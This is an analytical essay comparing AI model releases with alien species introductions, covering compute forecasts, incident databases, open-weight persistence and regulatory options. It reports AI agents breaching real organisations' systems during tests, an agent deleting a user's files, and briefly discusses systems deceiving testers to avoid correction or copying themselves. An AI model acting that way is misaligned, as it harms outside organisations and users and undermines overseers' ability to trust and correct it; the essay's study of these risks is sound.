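Some regulators single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would pass this threshold and higher ones.

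They assumed that the total computation used for AI would grow 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, leaving the rest for running models and experiments. They then assumed that each year's largest model would take about 5% to 50% of the training computation, and divided the training computation among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

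| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, median and 90% range | Added that year (median) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, median and 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | – | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 22 | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 32 | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 40 | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 48 | 81 (45–148) |

The number added each year rises steadily because of how computation was divided in the past. Models in each tenfold range of sizes together received about ten times as much computation as those in the range below. Each model also needed ten times as much, so each range contained about the same number of models. In the forecast, about 15 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest model grows about fourfold a year, it moves up by 0.6 of a tenfold range, so roughly nine more new models exceed a fixed threshold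 than in the year before.

The yearly number therefore grows by a similar amount each year, not by a similar percentage. If the threshold instead moves with the largest model, so that it counts only models within a factor of ten of the largest, the median forecast stays between 14 and 16 a year through 2028.

Early counts agree with the forecast. Epoch had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, compared with a predicted 23, although Kumar and Manning's forecast used the known size of that year's largest model. By April 2025 there were about 30, including two above 10^26. At that pace, the total would have reached about 45 by the end of the year, the same as the median forecast. But a few months of counts cannot show whether the yearly number will more than double by 2028.

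Kumar and Manning also checked what their method would have predicted for 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% range. This is weaker support than it appears, because they fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years, and because four of the 12 counts above fixed thresholds were zero.

In newer data from Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the computation used for AI also grew 3.3-fold a year, instead of the assumed 4.1-fold, the total for 2028 would be roughly 15 models lower by the reasoning above. Capacity and use can grow at different rates, but the effect on the total is small either way.

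The number of competing developers could matter more. Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train models at the largest scale, so that the biggest model uses a smaller share of the computation and leaves more for others. Stanford HAI instead finds that a few organisations increasingly dominate the frontier. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 notable models. If the largest model used twice the share that the forecast assumes, only about half as many models near its size could be trained.

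The medians could also be too low. Epoch's list of notable models leaves out some models that pass the thresholds, so Kumar and Manning regard their medians as closer to a lower bound.

### Power, cost and the pauses of 2026

Shortages of chips or electricity have not yet stopped growth in the world's computing capacity. Stanford HAI estimates that capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, in data centres able to draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state at peak demand. Growth does face local limits, though. Norway's grid operator stopped connecting new data centres until the government had a licensing plan, according to a November 2026 entry in the OECD's *AIM*, a monitor of news about AI harms.

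Cost may already have reduced the number of developers. In 2025, companies produced 87 notable models and universities produced one, although universities can still publish smaller models that do not qualify as notable.

In 2026, several developers also disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems, in most cases while under test:

- OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test had joined in.
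- Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.
- An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June. In November, according to the OECD, Australia's prime minister announced a new AI safety regulator in response.

A count of releases would miss harm that a system causes before release. Testing is meant to make a release safer, but it can also expose outsiders to a system that its developer has not yet judged safe.

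Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

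Shelving the model removes one release, at least for a time. The shorter pauses would be hard to detect in a yearly count, because a model released two weeks late usually still comes out in the same year. A longer stop would be visible. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, so three months without any would lower the world total by about five, or 5%, if other developers carried on as before.

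### Releases that stay in use

Kumar and Manning's totals are cumulative, so they do not show how many systems are still running. If developers released 95 notable models a year and withdrew each after two years, about 190 would be in use at any time. If they withdrew none, 950 would be in use after ten years.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 but kept it available to outside programmers. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but paying users complained and it restored GPT-4o for them within days. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 45 were available through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to the developer's model. The developer can close this connection if it discovers a serious flaw.

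Anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can keep running the model on their own machines. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) tracked 15 notable releases on Hugging Face between 16 June and 14 July 2026, with 4.3 million downloads in 30 days. This is not a count of users, because one person can download a model many times. If a developer found a dangerous flaw in August, deleting the original files would not remove the copies already made.

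This persistence matters most if a model remains useful or dangerous for years. People may abandon an old model once a better one appears, even if nobody can withdraw it. Download totals don't measure how many copies people still run, so the number of open models still in use is much less certain than the number of new releases.

### Two counts of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms caused by deployed AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether AI was involved closely enough to include it. Stanford HAI reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. RockCyber, a security company, reports that the 2024 total was 56.4% higher than the 2023 total, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. The percentage growth was therefore nearly the same in both years, and the absolute increase was larger in 2025.

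The OECD uses software to find and label AI incidents in news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the OECD's count averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, peaking at 435 in January. That average is more than ten times the roughly 30 a month that the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025.

The OECD's main running total also includes hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. In November 2026, these included a German official's prediction that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. A rise in such entries may reflect public debate more than damage.

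This total can fall, unlike a running total of first records. It was about 17,629 in a copy whose newest entry was from 14 September, but about 17,048 in a copy with an entry from 16 September. The software may have merged duplicate reports or changed their labels between the two copies. By 10 November, the total was about 18,935. That is an increase of about 1,300 or 1,900 in eight weeks, depending on the starting copy, so even short-term growth is uncertain.

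### More systems, more use or more reporting

AI incidents can go unrecorded for years, as alien species can. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Only 41 of the first 122 date from those three months. The additions include a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 that followed a facial-recognition search. At least 37 date from 2025, so the 2025 total will probably keep growing.

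The number of recorded incidents also depends on how much editors search. The database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, 108 in the next three months and 109 in the three after that, before the jump to 148. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of fake election videos in Kosovo and searched back through the local press for earlier cases. Without the 15 or so incidents that concern Kosovo, the total would still be 22% higher than in the previous three months, but he had also systematically collected other older incidents, including some involving self-driving cars. He warns that these clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

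More releases are unlikely to explain much of the growth in recorded incidents, which more than doubled between 2023 and 2025 while the number of new notable models fell by a fifth. Older models can still cause incidents, but the most common types of incident depend heavily on what people choose to do with AI. Scams, political manipulation and fake sexual images made up 43% of the incidents added from May to July 2026. A fraudster can use one system against thousands of victims, so these harms can grow without any new release.

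Greater use is therefore a likely cause, and a rate per system or per user would help to test it. But the result depends on the denominator:

| Year | Recorded incidents | New notable models | Incidents per notable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | 119 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 233 | 98 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 362 | 95 | 3.8 |

By this measure, the rate has tripled. But Stanford HAI also reports that uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023, while incidents grew about 2.4-fold, so incidents per upload have fallen by about a fifth. Neither ratio is a good estimate of risk, because most uploads have few users and one popular model can have hundreds of millions.

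Incidents per user would be a better measure, but there is no consistent series of user numbers. ComplexDiscovery, citing the same index, puts generative AI use at 53% of the population within three years. That figure covers one point in time and doesn't show how often people use generative AI or for what.

A survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and McKinsey comes closer to a usable rate because a defined group answers the same question each year. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, or from 2.4% to 4% of all organisations surveyed. Incidents thus became more frequent at affected organisations, but the share of organisations affected did not grow. The survey does not cover China, and organisations may not notice or admit every incident.

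The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though media attention to them seems to be growing. This does not show that AI is getting safer, because a surge of stories about investment or new products would lower the share even if the number of people harmed kept rising.

Separate rates for each type of harm would be more informative. Regulators could divide collisions involving self-driving cars by the distance driven, or deleted files by the number of tasks people give to agents. Atherton's figures are too coarse to calculate such rates. Incidents involving agents or cybersecurity made up 11% of the incidents added between February and April 2026 and 7% of those added between May and July, but the later batch closed before he had processed several important agent incidents from the end of July.

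None of these totals account for severity. Discussions in 2024 produced no agreed standard for a "serious" incident, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The OECD's monitor counted one incident when Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered, and also one when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website.

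## Whether alien arrivals are a fair model for AI releases

AI incident counts are too recent and too uneven to show how much risk each release adds. The alien species record is centuries longer, so people may be tempted to reason from one to the other. The argument would go like this:

1. People have kept introducing species that go on to establish, despite regulation.
2. AI releases resemble introductions in the respects that matter.
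3. Each release adds some risk of its own.
4. The harms last.
5. So we should judge the risk from AI over the whole series of releases, and not one release at a time.

The conclusion about AI releases could be right even if the comparison with alien species is poor. If each release adds risk and the harms last, the total grows regardless of what happened with alien species. A rough likeness is enough to illustrate how a long series of mostly harmless events does great damage, but forecasting AI risk from the species figures requires a much closer one.

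### Arrivals despite regulation

New alien species have kept establishing themselves while governments passed laws against them, but many of those laws cover few species. According to *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management* (2026), the European Union's list of invasive species of concern contained 65 animals and 49 plants after its 2025 update. Officials add a species only when there is strong scientific evidence that it causes harm, so a newly arrived species can spread while researchers collect that evidence.

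Continued arrivals under such rules show only that narrow rules don't keep new species out. The ballast-water rules in the Great Lakes suggest that regulation can work. The species record is therefore poor evidence that governments could not control AI releases.

### Attempts and successes

An AI release is comparable to an attempted invasion, whereas first records count only successful ones. The table matches each stage of an invasion with its closest equivalent for AI.

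| Species | AI system | Available counts |
|---|---|---|
| People introduce it | A developer releases it | Few for species, several for AI |
| It establishes | It stays in use without its developer's support | First records for species, only rough signs such as downloads for AI |
| It spreads and does harm | It does lasting harm in many places | Lists of invasive species; databases of AI incidents, which count events and not systems |

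We should therefore compare AI releases with introductions of alien species, which nobody has counted worldwide. Suppose developers release 1,000 systems in one year and 2,000 in the next, but only 50 from each year stay in use. Releases have doubled, but the equivalent of the first-record rate has not changed. If developers had instead released 1,000 again in the second year and 100 had stayed in use, that rate would have doubled.

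Rising AI releases are more like rising imports than rising alien species records. Higher imports brought more alien species, but for insects and molluscs, each additional unit of imports brought fewer new species than the last. AI releases might follow the same pattern because people have limited time to try new systems, but the available counts cannot show whether they do.

An established beetle also spreads without anyone choosing it, whereas most AI systems spread because people adopt them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise adoption in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.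 Use has probably grown since, but a system available to everyone may still have few regular users.

Software that people want can spread far faster than a beetle. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI systems as "infinitely scalable and replicable". A system that could find computers and keep copies of itself running without human help would closely resemble an established species. An open model that thousands of people choose to run also lasts, but it is more like wheat, which lasts because people want it.

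AI systems do not come from a fixed pool either. Developers can keep designing new ones, so they will not run out of systems to release, although cost, computing power or the law might limit releases. Past cases are also a poorer guide for AI than for alien species, because a developer can remove a fault from the next model or give it a dangerous new ability. The share of releases that do harm could therefore fall or rise quickly, and we cannot predict which from the share of alien species that become invasive.

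### Whether each release adds its own risk

Many AI products run on the same underlying model. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the 2000s, when worms spread by exploiting Microsoft Windows, which ran on many computers. If 100 products share a model, an attacker who finds a way past its safeguards may be able to exploit all of them, which makes them closer to one large risk than to 100 small ones.

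The danger may also depend on a fact that nobody yet knows. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a chance of about 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is a similar kind of risk, because its true probability may be zero and research could help to show whether it is. If so, this uncertainty would not add up from one release to the next. But astronomers can track an asteroid from a safe distance, whereas people may discover some facts about advanced AI only by using it.

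A release may add little risk if similar systems are already available. Policymakers call the risk a model adds, beyond what people can already do, its marginal risk. Suppose each new open model has an independent 20% chance of being good enough to help with a certain kind of attack. The chance that attackers have at least one suitable model is then 36% after two releases and 89% after ten, so an eleventh adds only about two percentage points. A model with a new ability could still add a great deal of risk.

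Developers also test and change their systems before release. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws on the way, and its makers shut it down and redesign it long before it controls anything critical.

Stowaways in cargo go through no such selection, but insects that scientists release to control weeds or pests sometimes do. The insects that scientists chose to control *Mimosa pigra* in Australia may therefore be a better model for AI than accidental arrivals. Deliberate release doesn't guarantee safety, though, since the harlequin ladybird was also released to control pests.

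Tests can miss serious faults. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which would not help detect the condition early. Tests can also do harm, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

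A more capable system might behave well in tests to avoid correction. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI. These methods are real advantages, but they have to keep improving as systems become better at deceiving, and past tests of weaker systems cannot show that they will.

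Some risks depend more on the user than on the system. The same model can write a persuasive email for a salesman or a fraudster, and may have no way of telling them apart. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be in places such as email filters, web browsers and staff training. AI can also improve these defences. Google, for example, has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software. A release that helps defenders more than attackers lowers the total risk, just as an introduced insect can reduce the total harm from alien species if it eats a damaging weed and little else.

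Systems that are safe separately may still be dangerous together. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI systems and the settings in which people build and use them form complex systems with many interacting parts. Such systems can suffer rare but large cascades, in which one failure sets off others. For example, two trading programs might each work well when tested alone but, when run together, respond to each other's sales by selling more until prices collapse.

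Each release changes the total risk by an amount that depends on which systems are already in use, and a release can also reduce that risk. This still supports judging releases as a series, because nobody can fully assess one without considering the others. But it rules out applying a single risk figure to every later release.

### How long the harm lasts

Developers can withdraw models that they host themselves, but not the copies of open models. However, the harm from a model can outlast it or end sooner. If a criminal uses a hosted model to steal medical records, closing the model will not make the records private again. An open model may remain in use for years after email filters start blocking the scams it writes.

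Suppose developers publish 50 open models a year, each of which does one unit of harm in its first year. If each model keeps doing one unit a year, the total reaches 500 units in the tenth year. If better defences halve the harm from each model every year, the yearly total never exceeds 100 units, even if nobody deletes any copies.

Alien species often do more damage as they spread. An old AI model could also become more harmful if people modified it or connected it to more powerful tools. Whether the harm from open models fades therefore depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers find new uses for the models. The claim that harms last is strongest for harms that nobody can reverse, such as deaths.

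### Earlier comparisons between AI and species

Some forecasters have compared AI with new species, but mostly to estimate the chance of a single catastrophe. Freitas-Groff gives newly capable species, including humans and invasive mammals, more weight than any of his other reference classes for superhuman AGI. His estimates of the chance of extinction within 50 years range from 0% to 67%.

The highest figure is the share of large-animal genera (groups of related species) that died out shortly after humans reached new lands. The lowest, zero, comes from introduced herbivores, which had no effect on the extinction of island birds. Much of the range in between depends on which species count as similar to AGI. About half of all large animal species disappeared after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff assumes that no other great ape has caused such losses, so the average across the eight great ape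 species is about 6%. The average across some 450 primate species is 0.1%.

How he averages these figures matters almost as much. His summary gives a weighted average of 6.7% over 50 years, while the body of the document gives 8.2%. The geometric mean in the summary, which is less affected by the largest values, is 0.5%. A reader could therefore cite the same class of species as evidence of a risk of one in 12 or one in 200.

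Freitas-Groff acknowledges that animals cause extinctions by means that may not apply to AI, such as predation and disease, but argues that these are all examples of a species expanding without regard to its neighbours, which an AI system might also do. He is unsure whether the estimates are too high or too low. They could be too low because AGI might be far more intelligent than any animal, or too high because people may be able to design it to be safe.

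He also gives estimates of how much of humanity's resources AGI would control, ranging from 5% to 60%. On average, these are far higher than his estimates of the chance of extinction.

Another of his classes may be more useful for ordinary AI releases. It covers rates of serious defects in products, including recalled cars, recalled meat, and drugs later withdrawn or found unsafe. The weighted average is 2.3%, though individual figures run from almost zero to 58.5%. He gives this class little weight because a faulty car is so unlike a misaligned AGI. That objection is weaker for a new chatbot or coding tool, which a company sells, supports and can often recall.

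In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses species data for a different purpose, to look for features that past disasters share. He counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. He then examines two waves of animal extinctions from the last 50,000 years. Among endangered species sorted by cause, he attributes about 360 cases to habitat destruction and 250 to invasive species, including diseases. Most of the 250 are amphibians.

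Steinhardt groups invasive species with epidemics because both involve organisms that copy themselves and reach victims that have not adapted to them. He thinks AI is similar because it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data, and perhaps coordinate in larger groups than people can. But he also notes that none of the many earlier technologies caused a catastrophe by his definition, which should lower our estimate of the chance that AI will.

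His explanation of why most predators do not cause extinctions is more informative than the resemblance. Prey usually evolve defences, and if they become rare, the predator starves and the prey recover. A predator generally wipes out a species only if the prey have not adapted to it and the predator has other food. By this reasoning, AI systems that need people to run power stations and make chips would be like a predator with only one kind of prey. The danger would grow if machines could do that work, or if AI systems improved faster than people could build defences.

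Steinhardt estimates a 5% chance that some catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and expects AI to add another 10 percentage points. The 5% comes from his historical data, but the 10 points are his own judgement, informed by the features AI shares with past causes and not calculated from the species record.

*Things usually end slowly* makes a more reassuring argument from similar history: extinctions and the collapse of civilisations have usually taken a very long time, so we need strong evidence before expecting a sudden end. It also says that the most likely mistake in this argument is treating these cases as a suitable reference class for existential risks. A slow decline would leave more time to respond, but only if people recognised it.

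### The case against such comparisons

People can easily choose an animal that supports what they already believe about AI. Someone who fears AI can compare it to rats introduced to an island, while someone who doesn't can compare it to sheepdogs, which people bred to be useful. Each comparison depends on assumptions about how AI will behave and provides no evidence for them.

It is harder to choose examples that suit a conclusion if you collect every case of a given kind before looking at how each turned out. The first-record database comes fairly close to such a collection because it includes harmless species as well as damaging ones. But it leaves out failed introductions, and crops and farm animals that never formed wild populations. Including them would make moving a species look safer, so the choice of database can greatly affect how risky introductions appear.

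In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinction as a reference class for human extinction by AI. They argue that it cannot be used to predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. This is a strong objection to calculating a probability from bird extinctions. It is weaker against the argument about repeated releases, which does not depend on a number from the species record. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that past events can offer qualitative insights.

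Their own position also depends on a comparison, because they assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for established patterns of adoption to apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Electricity is a better documented precedent than an invasive beetle for how businesses adopt a tool. But people who compare AI with a species are most concerned that it could act without instructions, and electricity is a less useful precedent for that.

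*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed how researchers compare AI with nuclear technology and found several uses for the comparison that do not depend on the two being similar. For instance, a comparison might raise a good question even if the answer turns out to be different for AI. Invasion ecology leads us to ask how many attempts failed and how long harm takes to appear. This is a good reason to study alien species, but it does not support the claim that AI releases resemble introductions.

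### Limits on total risk

If the risk comes from the series as a whole, a regulator could set a limit for the series and work out how much each release may contribute. If a government accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe over 20 years, and the risks are independent, each release could carry a risk of about 1 in 20,000 at a steady 10 releases a year. If releases started at 10 a year and grew by 25% annually, the limit for each would be about 1 in 340,000. A fixed safety standard for each release would therefore allow the total risk to rise as the number of releases grew.

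Nobody can measure risks that small. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in their newsletter, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%. If a government set a limit of 1% by 2100, the median expert's estimate would already exceed it, while the median forecaster's would be well below it.

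A good record on other predictions would not show which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better one would score higher. So a regulator could not use a developer's forecasting record to check the developer's claim that a release had a 1 in 340,000 chance of disaster.

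Limits on countable things would be easier to enforce. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading. A similar rule could pause new AI releases of a certain type once serious incidents passed a set number. The rule would respond to the combined effect of many systems, including effects that no test of a single system had revealed.

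Such a rule would make careful developers wait because of other companies' failures, and it would give every company a reason to hide incidents that might trigger a pause. Inspections and protection for whistleblowers would make incidents harder to hide. The rule would also come too late for a catastrophe that wasn't preceded by smaller incidents, so it could not replace precautions before release.

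### Approval and monitoring

Approval before release would work like New Zealand's permitted list, while a ban after proof of harm would work like the European Union's list. Waiting for proof matters less when a developer can withdraw the system. People may have made thousands of copies of an open model by the time regulators prove it is dangerous, so the case for approval before release is strongest for open models.

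Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring licences to build or distribute powerful AI. Malicious developers could ignore the rules, and enforcement would need ever more surveillance because the technical knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling. Licences could also leave the market to a few companies, in which case more products would share the same flaws and fewer researchers could study the models closely. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

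Shared flaws matter here because a policy meant to reduce the number of risky releases could make each failure larger. An approval process need not limit the number of developers, but an expensive one would favour large companies. A regulator could reduce this effect by examining only the most capable new models, and it could not assess the thousands of modified copies that people upload each day in any case. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also focuses on the most advanced systems, and warns against expecting absolute control over all AI development.

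A regulator could also approve a model in stages. A developer might first have to offer a new model to customers from its own computers for six months, and could publish the weights only if no serious flaw appeared. If 70% of serious flaws appeared in that time, the developer could fix them before anyone could make permanent copies. The other 30% would remain in the published weights, and users would wait six months for the open version. The regulator's decision would use experience with real customers, which the makers of the sepsis tool lacked when they judged it accurate.

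Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think regulators usually cannot identify AI's risks before people use it. They support strict rules for high-risk uses such as medical devices, along with early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events and legal protection for researchers. These measures would be useful whether the main danger were ordinary accidents or a superintelligent system. They would be least useful against a failure nobody could recover from, and the case for approval is strongest for that kind of failure.

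Monitoring would also have to cover releases that cause no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it includes only incidents that journalists chose to cover. Even a complete list of incidents would not show what share of systems do harm. Finding that share would require developers to register each major release, the model it was based on, roughly how many people used it, and when they withdrew it. Regulators would then have a record of all major releases, which ecologists lack for species that arrive by accident.
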